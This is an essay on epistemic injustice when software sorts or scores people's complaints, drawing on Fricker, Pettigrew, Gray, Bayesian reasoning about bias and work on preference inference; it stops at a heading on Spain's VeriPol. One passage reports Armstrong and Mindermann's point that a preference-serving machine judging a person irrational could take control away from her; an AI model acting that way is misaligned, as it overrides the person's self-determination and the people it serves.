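# Epistemic injustice when automated systems discount people's complaints

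## Complaints, credibility and epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice is a wrong that people suffer as knowers, when others fail to take in what they know or when they lack the words to express it. The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, and later writers have applied it to juries, doctors, police officers and immigration officials. It also bears on complaints, which public bodies, companies, police forces and online platforms increasingly use software to sort, score or answer. The software may determine how much a complaint counts before any official has read it.

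Suppose a tenant writes to a city housing office through its website. She says that the caretaker has entered her flat twice this month while she was out, that he had no right to, and that she wants a new lock. A program files her message under "neighbour disputes", finds four earlier complaints from the same address, and gives this one a low priority. It then sends an automatic reply thanking her and suggesting that she may have forgotten where she left her things.

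The tenant's message reports a fact (the caretaker came in), judges that fact (he had no right to) and demands something (a new lock). The report is either true or false, so the office can believe or disbelieve it. The judgement also depends on a rule, so the office could accept every fact in the message and still point to a clause in the lease that lets caretakers in. The demand is neither true nor false, and an office that believes the tenant completely may still refuse it because it has no money for locks. But if the office rejects the report of fact, the complainant (the person who reports a wrong, an error or a harm and asks for action) also loses the basis for the judgement and the demand.

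A complaint is well-founded if its central factual claim is true, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. Discounting a complaint means giving it less weight as evidence because of something about the complainant or how she complains. The automatic reply discounts the tenant's message in this sense because it addresses her memory instead of the caretaker's movements.

### Testimonial injustice

Miranda Fricker (2007) opens *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, with a scene from *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. When she tells Dickie's father, he answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that Dickie's father may well have kind intentions, since he sees a young woman under great strain and wants to bring her round to what he takes to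 be a more objective view. But he still silences her, by drawing on a shared picture of women as too intuitive to be rational.

Marge suffers a credibility deficit, which means she gets less credibility than the evidence warrants. Fricker calls such a deficit a testimonial injustice when prejudice causes it. Her central case is narrower and involves prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as gender, race or class. Such prejudices follow a person through work, school, court and politics, so the person suffers other injustices as well as being disbelieved. Fricker contrasts this with a panel of journal referees who are dogmatically opposed to a research method. Researchers who use the method get less credibility than they should, and Fricker counts this as a real testimonial injustice, but a local one because it does not affect them outside the journal. The example also shows that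 testimonial injustice can occur in writing, between people who never meet. Nearly everyone who complains through a web form also testifies in writing.

Without prejudice there is no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, however large the deficit. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance on the web, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he attacks a theory in her own field she gives his view little weight. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. Her mistake costs him credibility but does him no injustice, and Fricker holds to this even if the web search was hopelessly careless. She grants that the point is largely one of terminology, but it has consequences for complaints. A coding error that pushes the tenant's message to the bottom of the queue leaves her just as unheard as a bigoted clerk would, and yet by this definition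 it does her no testimonial injustice. Unwarranted discounting is therefore the wider category. (Whether a machine can be prejudiced at all is a separate dispute.)

People can also get more credibility than the evidence warrants, which Fricker calls a credibility excess. She does not count an isolated case as a testimonial injustice. She argues that credibility is not scarce, so giving one speaker too much need not leave another with too little. That seems right for conversation in general but much less so for complaints. A complaint usually sets one account against another, such as a tenant's against a caretaker's, and both cannot be true, so an excess of credibility on one side produces a deficit on the other. Fricker herself describes the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* as a zero-sum contest. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl, and some on the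 all-white jury find it close to psychologically impossible to trust him and distrust her.

### The size of a deficit

Richard Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, gives a numerical example of a credibility deficit. Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, does not know whether the central station is to his left or his right, and he gives each direction 50%. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. Cal's evidence about how reliable such directions are warrants 85% confidence that she is correct. He moves only to 70%, a deficit of 15 percentage points, because he thinks women give worse directions than his evidence indicates. He would have moved to 85% if a man had told him the same thing.

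A fifteen-point loss of credibility may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how much credibility the hearer requires. Fricker thinks prejudice usually makes a believable statement seem somewhat less credible, rather than making the hearer reject it outright, but sometimes the reduction is enough that the hearer no longer accepts it. An office that investigates any complaint it thinks at least 60% likely to be true would act on Elspeth's word despite the prejudice, while one that requires 80% would drop her complaint.

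Measuring the deficit in percentage points can also understate how much evidence the hearer has disregarded. In a second version of the story, Elspeth wears the badge of a mountaineering society. Mountaineers have a good sense of direction, so Cal's evidence now warrants 99% confidence, but he is only 90% confident. The deficit has shrunk to 9 points, and he may well think she is better at directions than he is. Yet the evidence supports odds of 99 to 1 and Cal has settled on 9 to 1, an elevenfold difference. In the first version, the evidence supported nearly 6 to 1 and he settled on a little over 2 to 1. A hearer can therefore sincerely think highly of a speaker and still discount her heavily.

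A credibility deficit does not have to change the outcome of a complaint. Pettigrew describes a police officer who hears a woman report that her husband has physically threatened her. The officer dismisses the report because he thinks women overreact, but sends officers anyway because protocol requires it. On Pettigrew's account, he has still wronged her. A review of complaint outcomes alone would miss this case.

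Some philosophers want a wider concept. Jennifer Lackey, as Pettigrew reports, argues that a hearer can wrong a woman while giving her exactly the credibility she deserves, if he would give a man too much credibility for the same statement. One can compare the credibility a complainant gets with what the evidence warrants or with what other complainants get, and the two comparisons can give different results.

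### Lying, biased, confused, uninformed

Pettigrew distinguishes several ways in which a hearer may think a speaker unreliable. The hearer may doubt her sincerity, as the jury doubts Tom Robinson's when they take him for a liar rather than someone who has misunderstood what happened. Or the hearer may accept that she is sincere but doubt her competence. Greenleaf thinks Marge has used a bad method, intuition, when in fact she has used a better one. Cal probably thinks Elspeth is using the right method but carrying it out badly. A hearer may also accept that the speaker has used a good method well but assume that she lacks the relevant evidence. In Pettigrew's example, someone underestimates how many people in a certain country have internet access, and so assumes that a person from there cannot have read what is only available online.

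The housing office could use any of these against the tenant. It could suspect that she is lying and invented the visits to get a free lock. It could call her biased and say that a grudge makes her blame the caretaker for everything, which would challenge her method of inferring an intruder from a moved chair. The reply it actually sent, that she forgot where she left things, treats her as confused, reasoning sensibly from a faulty memory. Or it could tell her that contractors were in the building that week and that she does not have the full picture.

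Calling a complainant biased or confused therefore challenges her competence, while calling her a liar challenges her sincerity, and she needs different evidence to answer each charge. Against a charge of lying, she can show that she has nothing to gain, or that she told a friend the same story on the day. Neither helps much against a charge of bias, because biased people are also sincere and often consistent. Most officials would want some evidence before calling someone a liar, because that accuses her of wrongdoing, but suggesting that she is upset or has misremembered can pass for tact, as it did with Greenleaf.

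### Silence

Testimony can fail earlier or more completely than it did for Tom Robinson and Marge, who at least got to speak. The philosopher Kristie Dotson has named two ways this happens, and *Epistemic Injustice*, Demirtas's short introduction to the field, illustrates both with a woman on a company board. In testimonial quieting, she makes a prediction, but her male colleagues reject it because prejudice keeps them from hearing her as someone who knows. In testimonial smothering, she expects that reaction and keeps the prediction to herself or trims it to what they will accept.

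Duwayne Brooks experienced something like quieting in its most serious form. On 22 April 1993 a gang of white teenagers stabbed his friend Stephen Lawrence to death at a London bus stop in a racist attack. Brooks, who like Lawrence was black, was the chief witness. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, a separate essay by Fricker, draws on the official inquiry's report to show how the police failed to hear him. They assumed there had been a fight and saw Brooks as part of the trouble, so they hardly asked him anything. Nobody used his help to search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been. When he did speak, they took his agitation for hostility instead of shock. They lost evidence they needed, and Fricker regards this as a main reason the investigation failed.

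Brooks's case differs from smothering, in which speakers cut short their own testimony, because he was willing to speak and the police did not ask him. The difference has practical consequences for complaints. An office that ignores the tenant's fifth message still has it, and an auditor could find it. If the automatic reply persuades her not to send a sixth, there is no record to check, and the falling number of complaints may look like an improvement.

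Fricker draws a political conclusion from the Brooks case. On one old conception of freedom, people are free only if nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily, and they are protected by their ability to contest such treatment, for example by reporting a crime or taking a dismissal to a tribunal. But people cannot contest anything before a body that is prejudiced against them. Fricker therefore holds that if complaints panels and police forces habitually disbelieve a group, that group is to that extent unfree, even in years when nothing bad happens to its members.

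### Hermeneutical injustice

In all these cases the speaker knows what happened and can put it into words. Fricker's second concept, hermeneutical injustice (the adjective means "to do with interpretation"), covers people who cannot. As Demirtas explains it, a woman whose boss harassed her before the 1970s had no concept of sexual harassment to describe it with. People around her called unwanted propositions flirting, and if she objected they said she had no sense of humour. She might have had trouble explaining to herself what was wrong, let alone to a personnel department. The lack of a concept was an injustice because journalism, politics, law and the universities, where people worked out shared ways of describing working life, had largely shut women out. No single hearer is to blame for the missing concept, although its absence shows up when one person tries to tell another what happened.

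Others have argued that people can suffer epistemic injustice even when they have the concept for their experience. A new mother may know that she has postpartum depression, and her doctor may still dismiss it as a personal failing. Demirtas reports the label "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where a group has the concept but those with authority refuse to use it. A complaint form with no category for what happened can leave people without the concept or keep them from using one they have.

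An observer can find it hard to tell testimonial injustice from hermeneutical injustice. A personnel officer in 1965 who heard "he keeps making remarks and it makes me ill" might have dismissed the complaint because he thought women oversensitive, or because he could not see what kind of wrong she was describing. Often it was probably both. A more open-minded officer would have judged her more fairly, but he would still have had no concept for the wrong, because nobody had one yet.

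### How government software handles testimony

In Fricker's examples, a person or a group of people hears another person's testimony. Catriona Gray (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems*, examines what happens to testimony when public authorities bring software into that exchange. She uses "AI" for both simple and advanced systems, but considers only those that produce a result about an individual and test or contest that individual's own account. She finds that these systems deal with testimony in three ways, which she calls obviation, diminishment and impugnment.

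Obviation occurs when an authority relies on data about a person and largely does without the person's testimony. One of Gray's examples is a system that American authorities used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It used 137 questions, some answered by the defendants and the rest from criminal records. A defendant might have to state how often he got into fights at school, but he could not add that he was the one being bullied, and he had no way of knowing what his answer would count towards. Gray concludes that such a system treats people as sources of information rather than as informants, much as someone might judge a person's age from their face without asking.

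Fricker uses the same contrast to explain what is wrong with testimonial injustice in general, but Pettigrew has a good objection. If Greenleaf had treated Marge even as a mere source of information, he would have come to suspect Ripley. His failure was to take no information from her at all. The objection does not apply to Gray's use of the idea, because a risk score does use information from the defendant but leaves out his own account of his life.

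With diminishment, the authority takes in the testimony but lets other evidence outweigh it. Gray's example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of workers for theft, fraud and false accounting because a faulty computer system showed money missing. The courts later found that the Post Office had wrongly presented the system as reliable. In effect, the workers had to prove that no money had gone missing. German asylum officials' use of dialect software seems to fit too, because the applicant's claim stays on file alongside the software's finding for or against it. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, if a person claims to come from Syria, the software checks whether their dialect is Syrian Arabic.

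Impugnment needs no contrary evidence, because the system assesses and reports on the quality of the testimony itself. Lie detection is the obvious example. *Programming the machine* examines iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project whose tools for screening travellers from outside the Union included deception detection. Such a detector casts doubt on a speaker's sincerity, whereas a program that marked a complaint down as muddled or overwrought would cast doubt on the speaker's competence.

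The three can overlap, as Gray says, and the tenant could meet all of them. The office might use repair data to decide which buildings to inspect, without opening any complaints, weigh her account against an electronic lock's log, or score her message for how credible it sounds. Obviation can waste the most evidence, though it looks the mildest because nobody calls her dishonest or confused. If Cal had ignored Elspeth, he would have stayed at 50%, which is 35 points below what her testimony justified and more than twice the deficit his prejudice produced.

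Gray accepts that a machine cannot hear speech as testimony or, on its own, form a belief about the speaker. She responds by studying officials, software and data as a whole, because together they determine how much weight a person's word carries.

### When a discount is warranted

An office does not have to believe every complaint. Some complainants lie, others are confused, and the people they complain about are also owed fair treatment. Fricker's rule is that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Fricker accepts that hearers have to rely on generalisations about kinds of speaker when they judge quickly, and that this can be proper if the generalisation is sound. Pettigrew similarly argues that if Elspeth really were as poor at directions as Cal supposes, and Cal's evidence showed it, 70% would be the right figure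 and she would have no grievance.

A discount should be judged by whether the evidence warrants it, and the truth of the complaint does not settle that by itself. Evidence that warrants 85% confidence still leaves a 15% chance that the speaker is wrong. Careful hearers will sometimes have good reasons to doubt a well-founded complaint, so one rejected complaint of this kind does not prove that anyone discounted it unfairly. A discount can also be unfair when the speaker is wrong. If Elspeth had pointed Cal in the wrong direction, his 70% confidence would have been closer to the truth than 85%, but still 15 points lower than the evidence warranted.

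## Explaining a complaint by the complainant's bias

An office that receives a complaint can ask how likely the complaint would have been if nothing wrong had happened. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the answer affects how strongly the complaint counts as evidence of wrongdoing.

Suppose a caretaker has wrongly entered the flats of 200 out of 1,000 tenants in buildings like the one in the housing example. The prior probability of a wrong, before anyone complains, is then 20%. If 60% of the wronged tenants complain, that makes 120 complaints. If 10% of the other 800 also complain, because they misremember, generally distrust the caretaker or want a free lock, that adds 80 more. So 120 of the 200 complaints are well-founded, and a complaint raises the probability that the tenant was wronged from 20% to 60%.

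Now suppose the office believes that 40% of unwronged tenants complain. It expects 320 mistaken complaints alongside the 120 well-founded ones, and the probability reaches only 27%. If it believes 60% do, it expects 480 mistaken complaints, and the probability stays at 20% (120 in 600). A complaint then provides no information, because wronged and unwronged tenants complain equally often. At 80%, a complaint would lower the probability to about 16% and so count in the caretaker's favour.

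The general rule is easiest to write in odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

odds after the complaint = odds before × P(complaint if wronged) ÷ P(complaint if not wronged)

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the complaint is if the wrong happened than if it did not. In the first three cases it is 6, 1.5 and 1. A theory about human error usually changes the denominator, the probability of the complaint if the wrong did not happen. Lying, bias and confusion all raise that probability, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The tenant, her message and the caretaker are the same in every calculation, and only the office's opinion of tenants changes. An office can write that opinion into software once and apply it to every message it receives.

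Showing that a complainant is biased does not by itself show that her complaint is worthless. Tenants with a grudge might complain 60% of the time when nothing has happened and 90% of the time when something has. A complaint from them is then 1.5 times as likely if something has happened, so it raises the probability that something has from 20% to 27%.

Prejudice can also enter through the prior. Pettigrew thinks this happened in Tom Robinson's case. Jurors may reasonably expect a defendant to deny the charge whether he is innocent or guilty, so Robinson's denial is weak evidence, and the verdict depends on how likely they found each story beforehand. On this reading, the jurors were prejudiced about what black men do, and they need not have thought black men dishonest. Similarly, an office that puts the chance of a caretaker entering a flat at 5% will reach only 24% after a complaint, even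 if it gives the complaint the full likelihood ratio of 6. The tenant is no better off, but correcting the office would mean changing its view of caretakers, since its view of tenants is already sound.

### A bias that the whole group may share

Several complaints should be stronger evidence than one. If the caretaker either enters flats throughout the building or does not, and tenants complain independently at the original rates, each complaint multiplies the odds by 6. Two complaints raise the probability that the caretaker enters flats to 90%, and three raise it to 98%.

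Suppose, however, that the office sees a 30% chance that the tenants as a group have some bias, such as a rumour about the caretaker, that makes each of them complain 60% of the time even if he has done nothing. Otherwise unwronged tenants complain 10% of the time, as before. The likelihood ratio for *n* complaints is now

0.6ⁿ ÷ (0.3 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ) = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1/6)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. It can never exceed that.

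| Complaints | Probability of a wrong, no shared bias | Probability of a wrong, 30% chance of shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 2 | 90% | 44% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 45% |

The third complaint adds about one percentage point, and all later ones together add less than that. Meanwhile, the office's estimated probability that the tenants are biased rises from 30% towards 68%, because the office expects many complaints from a building whether its tenants are biased or wronged.

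This arithmetic is correct, and if the 30% rests on good evidence, the office is right to stop at 45%. But that ceiling depends on the 30%, which the office chose before anyone complained. If the office had put the chance of a shared bias at 1%, enough complaints would have raised the probability to 96%. An outside witness can also raise it above 45%. If a visiting plumber who has heard no rumours reports the caretaker at the original rates of 60% and 10%, the probability goes from 45% to 83%, a larger increase than a hundred more tenants could produce.

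The calculation also assumes that biased tenants complain in exactly the same way as wronged ones. Real complaints contain details, and six tenants who separately give the same date and hour are unlikely to be repeating a vague rumour. A program that only counts messages ignores these details, so its ceiling is lower than that of someone who reads them.

### Working out what people want

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem in preference inference, which means working out what people want from what they do and say. The simplest method assumes that people choose what they like best, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that human errors are systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, so a model could predict their smoking perfectly and still be wrong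 about what they value.

Their alternative is to infer wants, beliefs and biases together. They describe a possible person by what she values, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future and how randomly she acts. Then they use Bayes' rule to calculate which of these possible people would most probably have acted as the observed person did. The main bias in their model is hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that reduces the value of a reward by dividing it by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* the strength of the bias. A person with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

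In one test, a figure on a map went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. The café trip was the second of the three, and the figure took a long way round, as if to avoid passing a donut shop. A model without the bias concludes that the figure prefers donuts, while the model with the bias gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought it preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points either way, that is not a clear majority, but it shows that many people will readily set aside what someone mostly does in favour of what they think the person really wants.

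In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain one figure's walk in their own words. Some thought the figure was avoiding temptation, and others thought it had set out for a noodle shop without knowing the shop was closed. Both explanations fitted the walk. The figure was a drawing and couldn't be asked for its reasons, so the researchers judged explanations against other people's guesses. The paper lists finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

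### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would settle such cases. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is *p(R)*. An observer sees only this behaviour and has to infer *p* and *R* from it.

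Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can be chosen that produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants. More observation does not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

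Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't solve the problem either. If a person wants *R* and pursues it with planner *p*, then someone who wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way behaves identically. Describing the second person takes hardly any more information, because it only adds two minus signs. Some of the simplest descriptions are absurd, such as one of a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. The description most of us would accept, with its particular mixture of aims and weaknesses, is probably more complicated.

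Suppose the tenant sends five messages and then stands outside the housing office with a placard. She may want privacy and have reasoned well from what she saw, or she may want privacy but see every moved chair as a sign of an intruder. She may not care about the caretaker at all and have learned that protest gets attention. It is even logically possible that she wants the caretaker in her flat and is very bad at getting what she wants. Her protest fits a real grievance and a mistaken belief equally well. If she is asked, her answers are more behaviour, which a determined person can explain in the same ways.

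The theorem does not make all these accounts equally believable. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as reasonable. The assumptions vary between cultures, and the paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So when an official decides that a protester is irrational, the judgement depends partly on the official's own normative assumptions. If a program classifies the protester as irrational, the assumption came from its designers or its training data.

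A mistaken verdict can also harm the complainant beyond the loss of her complaint. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine designed to serve a person's preferences. If it calculates that she pursues them badly, it also calculates that it can serve them better by taking control away from her. They note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, which is the main reason to object.

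### A biased person or a bad service

This is still the accepted view. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result and adds that a slightly wrong model of human error can lead to badly wrong answers. Work from 2026 has extended the result in several ways.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who choose between two options but sometimes don't pay attention and fall back on a default. Suppose 73% choose A over B. They may like A better, or they may like B better by the same margin but have a strong habit of picking A. For any guess about what people want, the paper gives a formula for the habit that would make the guess fit, so collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't rule out any guess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model can reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly but get her rewards wrong, and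 then mispredict what she would do if circumstances changed. It also describes how researchers can learn more from choices when they already know what someone wants. They know that a player serving in a match wants to win, so with some reasonable restrictions they can use the player's choices to work out what the player believes.

The result closest to complaints is in *From Observation to Intervention*, where Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can tell a biased person from an unbiased person in different circumstances. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each attempt succeeds, and gradually favours what seems to work. A biased user misperceives some results. For example, if a user mistakes half of all successes for failures, a service that works 80% of the time will seem to her to work 40% of the time, and she will behave exactly like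 an unbiased user of a service that really works 40% of the time. They prove that when bias distorts results at a fixed rate, as it does here, the two users produce identical patterns of action however long one watches. An observer who initially put the probability of bias at 50% still put it at 50% after 800 choices, and statistical classifiers trained on 10,000 histories of each type were right 50% of the time.

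An observer who can see the real results soon tells the two users apart. Studying the tenant's conduct therefore won't show a housing office whether she is oversensitive or the caretaker is intruding, but investigating the caretaker might.

Biechy and colleagues also simulated a test for confirmation bias, which makes people overlook results that contradict what they already believe. The observer secretly makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, but one with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test separated these two types almost completely after 16 to 27 rounds. But it did not help identify users who mistake successes for failures, the type most like an alleged chronic complainer. The researchers also warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes outside an experiment to which participants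 have consented. Their results show that a long record of someone's behaviour can provide no evidence of bias. But the simulated users never speak, so the results do not show how well an official could judge a person who explains herself.

Some systems already discount people's judgements in this way. Developers train language models partly on human opinions about which of two answers is better, and they use a number called the rationality parameter, β, to represent how closely they think those opinions follow true preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the context, so that opinions likely to reflect a bias count for less. In the standard model of these choices, if one answer is better by one unit, a person is *e* to the power β times as likely to choose it as the other. That is about 7.4 times when β is 2 and about 1.2 times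 when β is 0.2. When β is zero, both choices are equally likely, so the opinion has no effect. Varying β is sensible if it follows real lapses of judgement, but if β is too low for some group or topic, the system will discount what those people say too heavily, and nothing in their answers can reveal the mistake.

### False consciousness

Political theory has a version of this reasoning, in which people misjudge their interests because of their position in society. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts, 2024) traces it to nineteenth-century radicals, who struggled to explain why the oppressed put up with their oppression when they usually outnumber their oppressors. William Benbow answered in 1832 that the oppressed did not know their own worth and power, and that their rulers encouraged this ignorance. Engels and later Marxists called the condition false consciousness.

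Leiter (2024), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, distinguishes two mistakes people make about their interests: being wrong about what is good for them in itself (an intrinsic interest) and being wrong about the means of getting it (an extrinsic interest). He argues that Marx was mostly concerned with mistakes about means. One of Marx's targets was Thomas Malthus, who taught that relief for the poor would only increase their numbers and leave them worse off. A poor labourer who believed this would see no point in complaining about his poverty, since he would take it for a fact of nature. Ordinary evidence can reveal mistakes about means. If the tenant demands a new lock for privacy, but the caretaker's master key opens every lock in the building, the office can show her that the new lock will not help, though it has no comparable way to show her that she does not really want privacy.

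The idea was thus originally meant to discount contentment, which can be reasonable. At the rates in the first example, a tenant's silence lowers the probability of a wrong from 20% to 10%. But if wronged tenants have come to think that caretakers are allowed to go wherever they like, and only 10% of them complain, then silence is equally common among tenants who were wronged and those who were not, and the probability stays at 20%.

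People can also use the same theory to discount complaints, as the history of women's suffrage illustrates. A main example in Wilson's *Why They Know Not What They Do* (2021) is the British women who campaigned against their own right to vote. More than 420,000 women, mainly from the upper and middle classes, signed a petition against it. Wilson regards their leader, Mary Ward, as a relatively uncontroversial case of false consciousness, because her beliefs were ignorant, helped to keep women down and came from a society that kept women out of politics. But Ward used similar reasoning against the suffragists in the manifesto she wrote in 1889. She too explained other women's opinions by their position as women, arguing that women's normal experience could never give them the materials for sound political judgement that men had.

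Wilson lists four common objections to the concept: that it lacks a general explanation and is invented case by case, that critics who use it impose standards foreign to the people they criticise, that these critics may not have access to the right standards either, and that it blames victims. Wilson tries to answer only the first. The third seems to me the most serious for anyone judging complaints, since that person has a social position too.

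Maud Simkins, a wage-labourer who also opposed the vote, argued that working women already had jobs and housework, and that politics would be a third burden. Wilson classes her as falsely conscious too, because she thought women were domestic by nature. Even if she was wrong about that, she may have been right that she was overworked. An official who discounted everything she said because of her belief about women's nature would also dismiss a well-founded complaint about overwork.

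An official who dismisses complaints as the work of agitators is assuming that wronged and unwronged people complain equally often. If they do, they also keep quiet equally often, so the official cannot consistently cite everyone else's silence as a sign that they are satisfied.

### The case for attributing bias

People need to discount some of what they hear. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that nobody can accept or check every statement, and that recognising a biased source lets us move on quickly. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you says the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You would be foolish to keep giving his opinion as much weight as before.

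An office with thousands of complaints and a few investigators has the same need. Time spent on mistaken complaints leaves less for well-founded ones, and the people accused also have an interest in the office telling them apart. Knowledge of human error can also help the complainant. Pettigrew mentions that toothache is often felt in a different place from the damaged tooth. Drilling wherever the patient pointed would do harm. The dentist has a well-tested theory of this error, so they doubt one detail of the patient's report, the location, and take an X-ray to check it.

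In the cases of Aksel's father and the toothache, one could establish the source of error without deciding who was right. We can know that parents favour their children without knowing whether Aksel played well, and dentists learned about misplaced pain from other patients. Christensen requires that a reason to discount someone who disagrees with you be independent of the reasoning that led you to your own view. Without this requirement, one could argue that the caretaker did nothing, so the tenant who says he did must be biased, since she is neither stupid nor short of information. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and points out that we could use it against anyone who disagreed with us, including people who know far more than we do.

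It is easy to invent a bias. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) considers a dispute over colonies on the moon, in which supporters could be accused of absorbing Silicon Valley's love of technology and opponents of being Luddites. It asks whether "anti-tech populism" names a bias or is just another description of people who want to regulate technology companies. Offices can do the same thing when they call a complainant "vexatious" or "hypersensitive". If the only sign that a tenant is hypersensitive is that she complains a lot, the word redescribes her complaints without explaining them.

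### Evidence from outside the complaint

An office that wants to explain a complaint by bias should therefore have evidence of the bias that is independent of the complaint. It also needs to know how strong the bias is, measured by how often people like the complainant complain when nothing has happened. The formula requires this rate, and a generalization such as "tenants exaggerate" doesn't provide it.

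One way to measure complainants' bias is to study cases where the truth is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes researchers who gave people tasks with known goals and could therefore measure their typical errors without guessing what anyone wanted. An office could do the same by thoroughly investigating a random sample of complaints, including ones it was inclined to reject.

By this standard, the four earlier complaints from the tenant's address prove very little. If someone had investigated them and found that the caretaker was abroad each time, they would be good evidence that she is unreliable about him. If nobody investigated them, they are equally consistent with the caretaker having come in all four times. Counting them against her would make each ignored complaint a reason to ignore the next one, and a program trained on past decisions to recognise false reports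 can learn to do the same.

Even a real source of bias may not have affected the person. Ballantyne imagines that Aksel's father is a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. This training may cancel out the effect of being a father. An office should therefore look for anything that would counteract the bias it suspects. For example, a tenant who dislikes the caretaker may have kept a careful list of dates because she knew that, given her dislike, nobody would take her word for it.

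The official's own judgement needs the same scrutiny. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. According to Ballantyne's review, we judge others by their behaviour and ourselves by introspection, which detects most biases poorly. We also tend to assume that we see things as they are, and so infer that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who supported it did. Ballantyne concludes that good reasons to discount people who disagree with us are less common than we would like.

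American liberals and conservatives each accuse the other side of bias. To test these accusations, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, and concluded that both sides are biased. A comment beneath *Bias Is Blind*, the Association for Psychological Science's article on the study, cites a 2019 reply by Baron and Jost, who argue that the task in these experiments does not measure bias at all. If 51 experiments leave room for that argument, an official's impression that one complainant is biased deserves little confidence.

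Institutions have sometimes presumed bias as a rule, without looking for evidence of it. Ballantyne notes that Susan B. Anthony, charged with voting illegally in the nineteenth-century United States, could not testify in her own defence because the law presumed that a defendant's testimony would be biased. Defendants do have a motive to lie, but so do many other witnesses, and the defendant often knows most about what happened. People who complain usually have both an interest in the outcome and the relevant knowledge because the events they describe happened to them.

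### Denial as a symptom

A complainant who learns that the office thinks she is biased will probably deny it. The office has some reason not to be swayed by her denial, since the blind spot leads biased people to sincerely deny their bias. But unbiased people deny it too, so her denial does not show that she is biased. Ballantyne compares her situation to that of a pilot at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin the pilot's reasoning while leaving her convinced that it is good. Pilots with enough oxygen also feel fine, so feeling fine does not show whether a pilot has enough.

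Some explanations of bias also treat denying the bias as a symptom of it. Suppose the office starts with its 30% suspicion that the tenants share a bias, and assumes that biased tenants would deny it 95% of the time and unbiased tenants 50% of the time. One denial raises the suspicion to 45%. If the office treats each repetition as new evidence, five denials raise it to 91%. The likelihood ratio for complaints then cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1. With that limit, any number of complaints can raise the probability of a wrong to at most about 22%, down from 45% before the denials.

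The calculation contains two errors. The 50% figure is far too low, because most people whom an office wrongly calls biased will object. With a realistic figure, a denial would barely change the result. Repeated denials also add little, because someone who has denied something once will generally deny it again.

Often the office would also treat an admission as proof of bias. But under probability theory, if a denial raises the office's suspicion, an admission must lower it, because the suspicion before asking must equal the average of the suspicion after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. An office that would become more suspicious whatever the tenant answered has learned nothing from asking her, and should either have been more suspicious already or not be more suspicious now.

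Nothing the complainant does can correct a model like this. If she argues, she seems to confirm that she is biased, and if she gives up, the office loses the complaint that might have led it to check. Even a witness who supports her may seem to share her bias. To be able to correct the model, the office has to decide beforehand what evidence would lower its suspicion, such as a list of dates that matches the caretaker's rota, and then check the rota.

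## Scoring reports as false and complainants as unreliable

Investigating complaints takes staff time, and an office can use software to decide which ones to investigate. Some programs estimate how likely a statement is to be false, while others score the complainant by how their earlier complaints turned out. For six years, Spain's National Police used a program that scored statements, and its developers published enough about it to show how useful such a score is.

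### How VeriPol worked

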